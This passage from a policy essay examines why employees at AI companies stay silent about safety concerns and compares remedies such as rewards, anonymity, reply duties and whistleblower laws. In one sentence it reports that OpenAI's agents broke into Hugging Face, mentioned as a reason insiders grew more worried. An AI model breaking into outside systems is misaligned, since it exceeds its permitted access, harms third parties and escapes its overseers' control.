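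Six of the 16 anonymous cases come from OpenAI and five from xAI. Conditions may be worse at these companies, journalists may pay them more attention, or their staff may be more willing to talk. A company where everyone was too frightened to contact a reporter would not appear in the collection.

The Future of Life Institute's record of incidents by company has the same weakness. Up to late 2025, it listed no reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Employees there may have had nothing to report, or no safe way to report concerns. The record also includes disputes that have little to do with dangerous models. Its new Google case involved William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director who said his supervisor had blacklisted him after he reported misconduct that included drunkenness at work. Its xAI entry describes a leak about a project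 for which the company asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces to train the Grok model.

Such cases can show how a company treats complaints in general, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat warnings of catastrophe. The institute also signed AIWI's campaign for published policies, so the two organisations' findings are not entirely independent.

Employees at leading AI companies were worried about safety well before the events of 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern among them. A lack of concerns therefore can't fully explain their silence.

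### Open letters and public resignations

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is only limited evidence that AI employees are unafraid to speak, because two of the employers endorsed it, and employees run little risk of retaliation for signing something their employer supports.

Signers also needed no secret information and accused no colleagues. The letter had more than a thousand names, so there was little reason to single anyone out, and in some teams not signing may have been more awkward than signing.

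The engineer could sensibly sign the letter and still keep quiet about the shortened test. If her signature has a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a harm worth 100 points, and signing relieves 2 points of moral burden, her reasons to sign total 3 points. If her employer and colleagues approve, she has almost no reason not to sign, so she does. Her reasons to report the test are much stronger, at 35 points, but her reasons to keep quiet total 45, so she doesn't report it. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of concern about AI but poor evidence that the signers would report their own employer.

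Several researchers resigned publicly, and others spoke out while keeping their jobs. The table draws on Scripps News, Common Dreams and The Irish Times.

| Person | Position in 2026 | Public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig | Resigned from OpenAI in February | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to maximise engagement |
| Mrinank Sharma | Resigned in February as head of safeguards research at Anthropic | "The world is in peril"; it is hard to make sure that principles guide actions |
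| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June, spoke in September | Many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone |
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic in September | Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards superintelligence |
| Evan Hubinger | Still at Anthropic in September | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, though present models pose little risk |
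| Julie Steele | Still at OpenAI in September | AI companies need to "slow down" |
| Andreas Kirsch | Still at Google DeepMind in September | Worried that AI "will kill us all" |

The last three still had jobs to lose when they spoke, so they are the best evidence against the view that employees are afraid to speak. Hubinger and Kirsch also spoke before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own call to slow down. Six people told The New York Times, whose report The Irish Times republished, that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. This supports the companies' claim that staff can disagree openly.

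But all seven warnings, as news outlets reported them, concerned a company's direction or the whole industry. Hitzig's came closest to criticising a particular decision, but the press had already reported OpenAI's interest in advertising. None of the seven described a hidden test result or named a manager who had suppressed one. An employee who did either would be easier to identify and punish, and would need more proof. The warnings also came before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October, so they can't show whether employees still feel as free to speak.

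General alarm about AI is also fairly common in this field. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10%, according to SMARTmania. About a tenth of those invited responded (1,489 people), and they may have been more worried than those who didn't.

Palisade's interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are even less representative. Palisade recruited through its own contacts, safety staff are over-represented, and it had published only 12 of its 22 interviews. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. The interviews show that some insiders will discuss extinction on camera, but not whether they would tell a regulator about a recent test.

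The events of September give the status view some support. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist" and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Others spoke out within days of Coxon's resignation, although their contracts and legal protections had not changed. Fear of looking extreme would explain why seeing someone else go first helped. However, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, so some people may have spoken out because they had become more worried about AI.

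### Data that would settle the matter

AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the barriers to speaking up, so it could provide the first direct comparison of deterrents at frontier developers. AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. But every question is optional, and participation is voluntary. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, yet says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false responses. Frightened employees might notice this and stay away, which would make the survey understate fear.

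To test whether older findings apply to AI developers, researchers would also need to ask the same questions of similar engineers elsewhere, such as at chip makers or drug companies. They would again need about 385 silent employees in each group to detect a difference in fear of retaliation of 50% versus 40%. If 8% of staff had kept quiet about something serious in the past year, researchers would need about 4,800 responses from each group to find that many. If the share were as high as Movchan's 82%, they would need about 470.

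The planned stock market listings could help test whether equity deters employees from reporting concerns. Companies usually stop employees from selling shares for several months after a listing. After that, employees can sell their vested shares, so they have less to lose if the share price later falls or the company punishes them by disputing their holdings. Researchers could compare how many concerns employees with large and small holdings report before and after the restriction ends. If reports rose mainly among those with large holdings, equity had probably been keeping some of them quiet. A listing also brings new legal protections, but these would cover both groups.

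The comparison would have to include former employees, since newly rich employees may resign instead of reporting concerns. Companies would also have to let independent researchers link reports to shareholdings without revealing names. With the same access, researchers could compare foreign employees before and after they gain permanent residence to test whether work visas deter them from reporting.

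## Which remedies lead more employees to report

Each explanation for why employees stay silent implies a different remedy. If they mainly fear retaliation, a law that protects their jobs should produce more reports. If they mainly fear losing status, concealing their names should work better. If they think nobody will act, neither remedy will help much unless someone is required to investigate and reply.

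Evidence on remedies therefore also tests the three views, but unevenly, because experiments have mostly studied money and legal protection and have hardly studied a duty to reply. The table matches each remedy to the terms of the engineer's inequality.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Lowers r, the chance of retaliation, and may lower L, the loss | Colleagues' disapproval, and doubt that anyone will act |
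| Anonymity | Lowers r and S, the loss of status, for as long as it holds | Doubt that anyone will act, which it may increase |
| Financial reward | Adds a possible payment to the reasons to speak | All three deterrents, though the payment may outweigh them |
| Duty to reply | Raises p, the chance of action, if a real investigation comes first | Retaliation and loss of status |

### Paying people who report

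Financial rewards have more experimental support than any other remedy. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier, which found that these rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment also crowds out moral motives. An employee who would have reported out of duty might feel that taking money makes the act less worthy, or worry that others will think she did it for the money. This effect could prevent many reports if most whistleblowers resemble the 30 famous ones, nearly all of whom had a moral motive.

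Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested financial rewards and public judgement together in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers*. Participants could report a fraud that benefited their firm but harmed the public. Rewards made them more likely to report it and did little to weaken the influence of expected public judgement. That judgement encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm and discouraged it when the public was less aware of it.

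This second result is bad news for the engineer because few people could say whether four days was long enough to test a model, though most understand why a forged invoice is wrong. She can't count on public approval to make up for her colleagues' disapproval, at least until someone explains the danger in plain terms.

Outside the laboratory, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds in health care but only 14% in industries where whistleblowers can rarely sue for a share of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care because the government pays for so much of it. But health care also differs from other industries in other ways, and its frauds may be easier for employees to spot.

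The sums that reward programmes recover are weaker evidence that rewards lead more employees to report. Senator Chuck Grassley said that whistleblowers helped the US government recover $5.3 billion under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025 (Capitol Releases, 2026), but some of them would have reported without a reward, as most of the drug-company whistleblowers apparently set out to do.

If rewards lead more people to report, that doesn't favour one view over the others, because money can outweigh fear of any kind. But it does count against an extreme version of the futility view, because a reward that depends on success is worth little to someone who expects to fail. A $400,000 award is worth $100,000 on average to an employee who puts the chance of success at 25%, and $8,000 to one who puts it at 2%. Many of the people who came forward for a reward must therefore have thought their report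 had some chance of success. Results from experiments may not carry over to AI companies, though, because participants can trust the experimenter to apply the rules, while employees have no assurance that the rules will be applied.

### Protection and false reports

In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower protection*, compared legal protection for anyone who claimed to believe that wrongdoing had occurred with protection that depended on the facts. The easier standard produced more reports, both true and false. The false reports gave participants playing prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to wrongdoing. The stricter standard reduced these problems.

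The increase in true reports supports the view that fear of retaliation keeps employees from reporting, since protection can only matter to people who fear punishment. The prosecutors' response also supports the view that employees stay silent when they expect nothing to be done, because a law that reduces fear could make each report less likely to lead to action.

However, a strict standard would work badly for the engineer. She may not learn whether her judgement about a test was correct until something goes wrong. If the law protected her only if she turned out to be right, she would have to decide whether to report without knowing if she was protected. American AI bills mostly protect employees who have a reasonable belief, which excludes made-up claims but allows for honest mistakes.

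Some federal employees in the 1980s kept quiet despite legal protection, though the surveys can't show how many more would have done so without it.

Another objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose a company would gain $8 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is $20 million. If the regulator fines 60% of companies that skip the test and 10% of those that run it, skipping adds $10 million to the expected fine, which is more than the company would gain. If false reports raise the 10% to 30%, skipping adds only $6 million, so it becomes more profitable than running the test.

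This reply is right about fines but leaves out the time investigators spend on false tips. Beri and Baker themselves report criticism that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. At about 25,000 tips a year, each person would have to handle two or three every working day. Even when investigators recognize a tip as false, reviewing it delays their work on true ones. A reward program therefore needs a budget for sorting reports, and probably a rule that lets the office bar people who repeatedly file worthless ones.

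### Concealing who reported

Anonymity is the only remedy in the table that reduces both retaliation and loss of status. In the earlier example, the engineer's reasons to speak total 35 points and her reasons to stay quiet total 45. Suppose she can report anonymously and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will identify her. Her expected loss from retaliation falls from 30 to 6 and her expected loss of status from 15 to 3, so her reasons to stay quiet total 9. Anonymous reports may be harder to follow up, so suppose the chance of action also falls from 25% to 10%. Her reasons to speak then total 20, which is still more than 9, so she reports.

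Anonymity protects an employee much less if only eight people saw the test result. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the company will identify her, her reasons to stay quiet add up to 27 and she doesn't report. An office that takes reports can protect its own records, but it can't raise the number of possible sources from eight to 800. It could at least avoid telling the company details that only a few people know.

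Beri and Baker suggest letting people send tips through a lawyer or an online platform. A lawyer can pass on questions without revealing the client's name, which would prevent much of the fall in p. A two-way messaging platform can do the same and is free for the employee.

There is no good experimental evidence on how many more employees would report if they could do so anonymously. The anonymous AI cases that AIWI counted show demand for anonymity, but not how many of the people who reported would have kept quiet without it.

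### Channels that must answer

The evidence on internal reporting systems comes mostly from the companies that use them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used records from a large provider of such systems and found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines. This finding is a useful reply to executives who see a rising number of reports as a sign of trouble.

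The study is weaker evidence that a better channel produces more reports, because a company that already takes problems seriously may receive more reports and have fewer lawsuits whatever system it buys. The study also didn't isolate the effect of replying to the person who reported, so this remedy, which follows most clearly from the futility view, remains largely untested.

Replies should still help, but only if they address the evidence, so that employees can tell a careful rejection from neglect. If a company sent the engineer six polite messages and released the model unchanged, she might trust the channel less than if she had heard nothing.

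### What the law protects in December 2026

Two California laws already cover many employees of frontier developers, and European law covers some others. The table compares these laws with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main federal proposal, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| Law | Warnings it protects | Protected recipients | Duty to reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
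| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Violations of any law or regulation | Government, or someone with authority inside the company | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or someone with authority inside the company | Monthly updates, for reports through the internal anonymous channel | In force since January 2026 |
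| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channels and public authorities; the public in some cases | Normally within three months | Applies since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific danger from AI, security vulnerabilities, or violations of federal AI law | Government, or inside the company | None | Pending |

Section 1102.5 covers both public and private employees and bars employers from adopting policies that prevent whistleblowing, but it doesn't protect warnings about dangers that are legal.

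SB 53 reduces that gap by protecting warnings of catastrophic risk and by creating new duties whose violation employees can report. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the engineer's company had promised three weeks of testing in that framework and allowed four days, it may have violated SB 53, and she could then claim protection for reporting a violation. If the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, she would again be disputing the company's judgement, so a vague framework protects the company from both penalties and its own staff's reports.

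SB 53 sets a high threshold for dangers that don't breach a duty. When it was still a bill, the Institute for Law & AI gave the example of a model that provides very effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The draft didn't cover this example because it included only a few listed kinds of harm. Legislators later lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, but the final law still covers only listed kinds of harm, so the example remains a problem.

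SB 53's special protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They probably cover an engineer who tests models, but not a finance employee who reads an alarming message about one of those tests.

Each large developer must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter. These requirements are the closest American AI law comes to addressing employees' belief that reporting is futile. The company breaks the law if it misses an update, and the concern reaches officers and directors even if a manager would prefer to forget it. But the company still does the investigating, and until the launch it could meet the monthly requirement by saying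 only that the matter is under review.

SB 53 also makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. The employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Section 1102.5 cases follow the same approach. This helps an employee who was fired soon after a report more than one who slowly lost computing power and good assignments, because the second employee first has to connect each small harm to her report.

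Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Under the Directive, recipients must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, though an authority can take six months in justified cases. If nobody takes appropriate action in time, the employee may go public and keep her protection, provided she has already reported to an authority. She may also go public immediately if the breach could be an imminent danger to the public.

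That rule allows wider disclosure when a report is ignored, which none of the American laws in the table does. It also gives the recipient a reason to reply on time. Its main limits are that the employee must point to a breach of the Act and that an engineer in San Francisco would struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer. The three-month period would also end well after a launch that is two weeks away.

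According to Sayidali and colleagues, most American states protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. The Institute for Law & AI adds Illinois, whose law covers employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger". An engineer in Chicago may therefore have better protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law than a colleague at the same company's California headquarters.

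### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend something like the Illinois standard to AI workers nationwide. "Substantial and specific" excludes vague fears about the future of AI but doesn't require 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had protection under this wording for decades, and that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. The engineer could probably meet the standard if she named a dangerous capability and the test that would have measured it, but saying "We should have tested for longer" might not be enough.

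The bill would also make contracts that waive these rights unenforceable and prevent companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. It covers former employees and contractors. Legal 500 says it would allow six years to bring a claim, compared with the 90 days that aviation workers like John Barnett have. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double the pay she lost.

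Doubling lost pay helps some employees much more than others. An engineer on $400,000 a year who spends a year out of work would receive $800,000. A well-known researcher on the same salary who finds an equally well-paid job in a week would lose about $7,700 in pay and receive about $15,400, even if she forfeited unvested shares worth far more. The value of the law to her would depend on whether a court also compensated her for those shares.

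The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards and does not require anyone to respond to reports, so it is almost entirely a remedy for retaliation. Its supporters present it that way, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* treats the chilling effect of severance and nondisclosure agreements as the main problem. If the futility view is right, and employees stay silent because they expect reporting to change nothing, the bill could work as intended and still leave many of them silent.

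Grassley's bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions on the day he introduced it, and Legisletter listed no later action as of June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking a series of bills that way before the election recess. Grassley's attempt evidently failed too, because the bill was still pending on 5 November.

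The other route is the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to it with nearly identical protections. The table shows the bill's progress since then.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | A Senate motion to begin debate fails, 50–46 | MeriTalk |
| 22 July | The House passes its own version, 219–206 | MeriTalk |
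| Mid-October | The Senate's version has passed only in committee | Cooper and Burke |
| Early December | Negotiators have yet to release the final text | Eastland |

The dates come from MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*; Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026); and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland reports that leaders agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the final package. She doesn't mention the whistleblower amendment, but her article is about chips, so the omission is little evidence of the amendment's chances.

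If the amendment fails, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that many have promised to investigate AI companies. That could help the bill, which has sponsors in both parties, though Grassley would no longer lead the Judiciary Committee.

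Congress could also weaken state law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI systems, would replace state frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its sponsors (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would override state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A version from November would let more protective state laws stand.

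Whistleblower protection isn't on that list, so SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive. But if California could no longer require companies to follow their published frameworks, employees would have fewer violations to report, so the protection would cover less. In 2026, Utah considered a frontier AI bill that would have let whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

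### A reward compared with $2 million of equity

None of these laws pays whistleblowers. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI programme should, and suggest starting from the 10–30% of the penalty that the SEC pays. The reward would then depend on the size of the penalty. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, much less than the nearly $2 million in vested equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked.

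| Total penalty | 10% reward | 30% reward |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation at SB 53's maximum) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $6.7 million | $670,000 | $2 million |
| $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |

For a reward to match the equity, the company would have to pay the maximum penalty for about seven violations at the higher rate, or 20 at the lower one. Raising the percentage doesn't solve the problem, because even the whole penalty for one violation would cover only half the equity. Beri and Baker explain that a reward also has to stay below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and her company could break the law together, pay the fine and share the profit.

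This comparison treats both the reward and the loss as certain. Suppose instead that the engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that her report leads to a penalty and a 30% chance that she loses $2 million. Under SB 53's cap, her expected reward is then at most $75,000, while her expected loss is $600,000. For the expected reward to match the expected loss, the penalty would have to be $8 million if she received 30% of it, or $24 million if she received 10%.

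Copying the SEC's rules exactly would be even worse, because they apply only when penalties exceed $1 million, and the penalty for a single SB 53 violation can't be more than that.

Rewards could work better with a higher cap. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, and a 10% reward would be $30 million. The EU doesn't offer such rewards, but a country that combined European fines with American rewards could easily offer more than most employees' shares are worth. It would also attract far more tips, and people with weak evidence would have a strong reason to submit them.

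A reward paid as a share of the penalty can't help when no law has been broken, because there is no penalty. An engineer whose company kept every promise and still released a dangerous model would get nothing. To reward her, the government would have to pay a fixed sum from public funds for a warning that proved useful, and an official would have to decide what counted as useful.

### Beri and Baker's ten recommendations

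Beri and Baker propose an office that covers the whole AI industry and group their ten recommendations under five headings. The table summarizes each recommendation and shows how well the evidence supports it.

| Recommendation | Deterrent it mainly addresses | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a large share of the penalty | Any, if the payment is big enough | Well supported, but weak without the second |
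| 2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law | Futility, indirectly | Essential to the first |
| 3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively | Retaliation | Supported; enforcement matters most |
| 4. Offer witness protection after threats of violence | Retaliation | Rarely needed, so cheap to include |
| 5. Accept anonymous tips | Retaliation and status | Plausible, weaker in small teams |
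| 6. Secure the office's own systems | Retaliation and status | Necessary for the fifth |
| 7. Provide enough staff and money to process tips | Futility | Probably the most important |
| 8. Publicise the programme and require training | Lack of awareness | Useful, with a hidden benefit |
| 9. Build trust by showing that the office is effective | Futility | Right aim, weak means |
| 10. Advise people who are unsure whether to report | Doubt about proof | Strong, and often overlooked |

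The third recommendation would have the most effect if officials acted "proactively," as it says. At present a whistleblower usually has to notice the retaliation, find a lawyer and file a complaint. An office could instead ask each whistleblower how she is being treated three, six and twelve months after she reports, and ask the company about any change in her pay or duties. That would catch some gradual retaliation. It wouldn't help anonymous reporters, because the company mustn't learn who they are.

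If training is mandatory for everyone, managers learn nothing from attendance alerts like those a former insider described to AIWI. Beri and Baker don't discuss this benefit.

One proposed remedy is for government officials and industry leaders to endorse the reporting channel. An employee who distrusts her chief executive is unlikely to be reassured by his endorsement of a channel for reporting concerns about him. It would be more convincing to publish how many tips a qualified person read, how long that took, and what share led to some action. SB 53 is a first step toward this, because from 2027 California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports employees make under it.

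The tenth remedy addresses the most common concern in the 2010 federal survey, having too little proof. An adviser could tell the engineer whether her evidence meets the legal standard, and which test record would strengthen it, before she risks anything. Beri and Baker also recommend such advice because many whistleblowers are under severe stress. The adviser should probably work separately from the investigators, so that the engineer can ask a question without starting a case.

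The most obvious omission from Beri and Baker's recommendations is a requirement that the office reply to employees who report. Beri and Baker rightly stress processing tips well, but an employee can't know how well the office handled her tip unless it tells her. Apart from anonymity, the recommendations also do little to protect employees from losing status, though this is hard to fault because no office can make colleagues friendly.

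They also warn against introducing everything at once, because very high penalties and rewards could turn companies against other rules, such as audits. They suggest that a programme might start with a few laws and expand. This is politically sensible, but such a programme may pay few rewards and resolve few cases in its first years, when employees are deciding whether to trust it.

### Keeping trade secrets out of the wrong hands

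Companies object to broad protection mainly because it could protect the theft of secrets. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring away one of its employees.

The usual way to protect trade secrets while allowing reports is to limit who may receive the information. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act takes a similar approach and also covers reports of dangers. Bullock and Arnold note that this act protects reports made to appropriate officials or inside the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups. A competitor gains nothing from a report to a government office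 that can keep it secure.

This answers the objection about theft, but it leaves employees with no protected way to take a report further when officials ignore it. Under the European rules, an employee in that position may be able to go public. The limit also seems to exclude independent evaluators such as METR, who are neither officials nor company staff. The bill would therefore probably not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, which was partly about what they could tell an evaluator.

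Legislators could close some of this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients and holding them to the same confidentiality rules as officials. An evaluator would understand the engineer's four-day test faster than most agencies could. But the evaluator couldn't stop the launch, so it would need permission to pass her warning to an authority that can.
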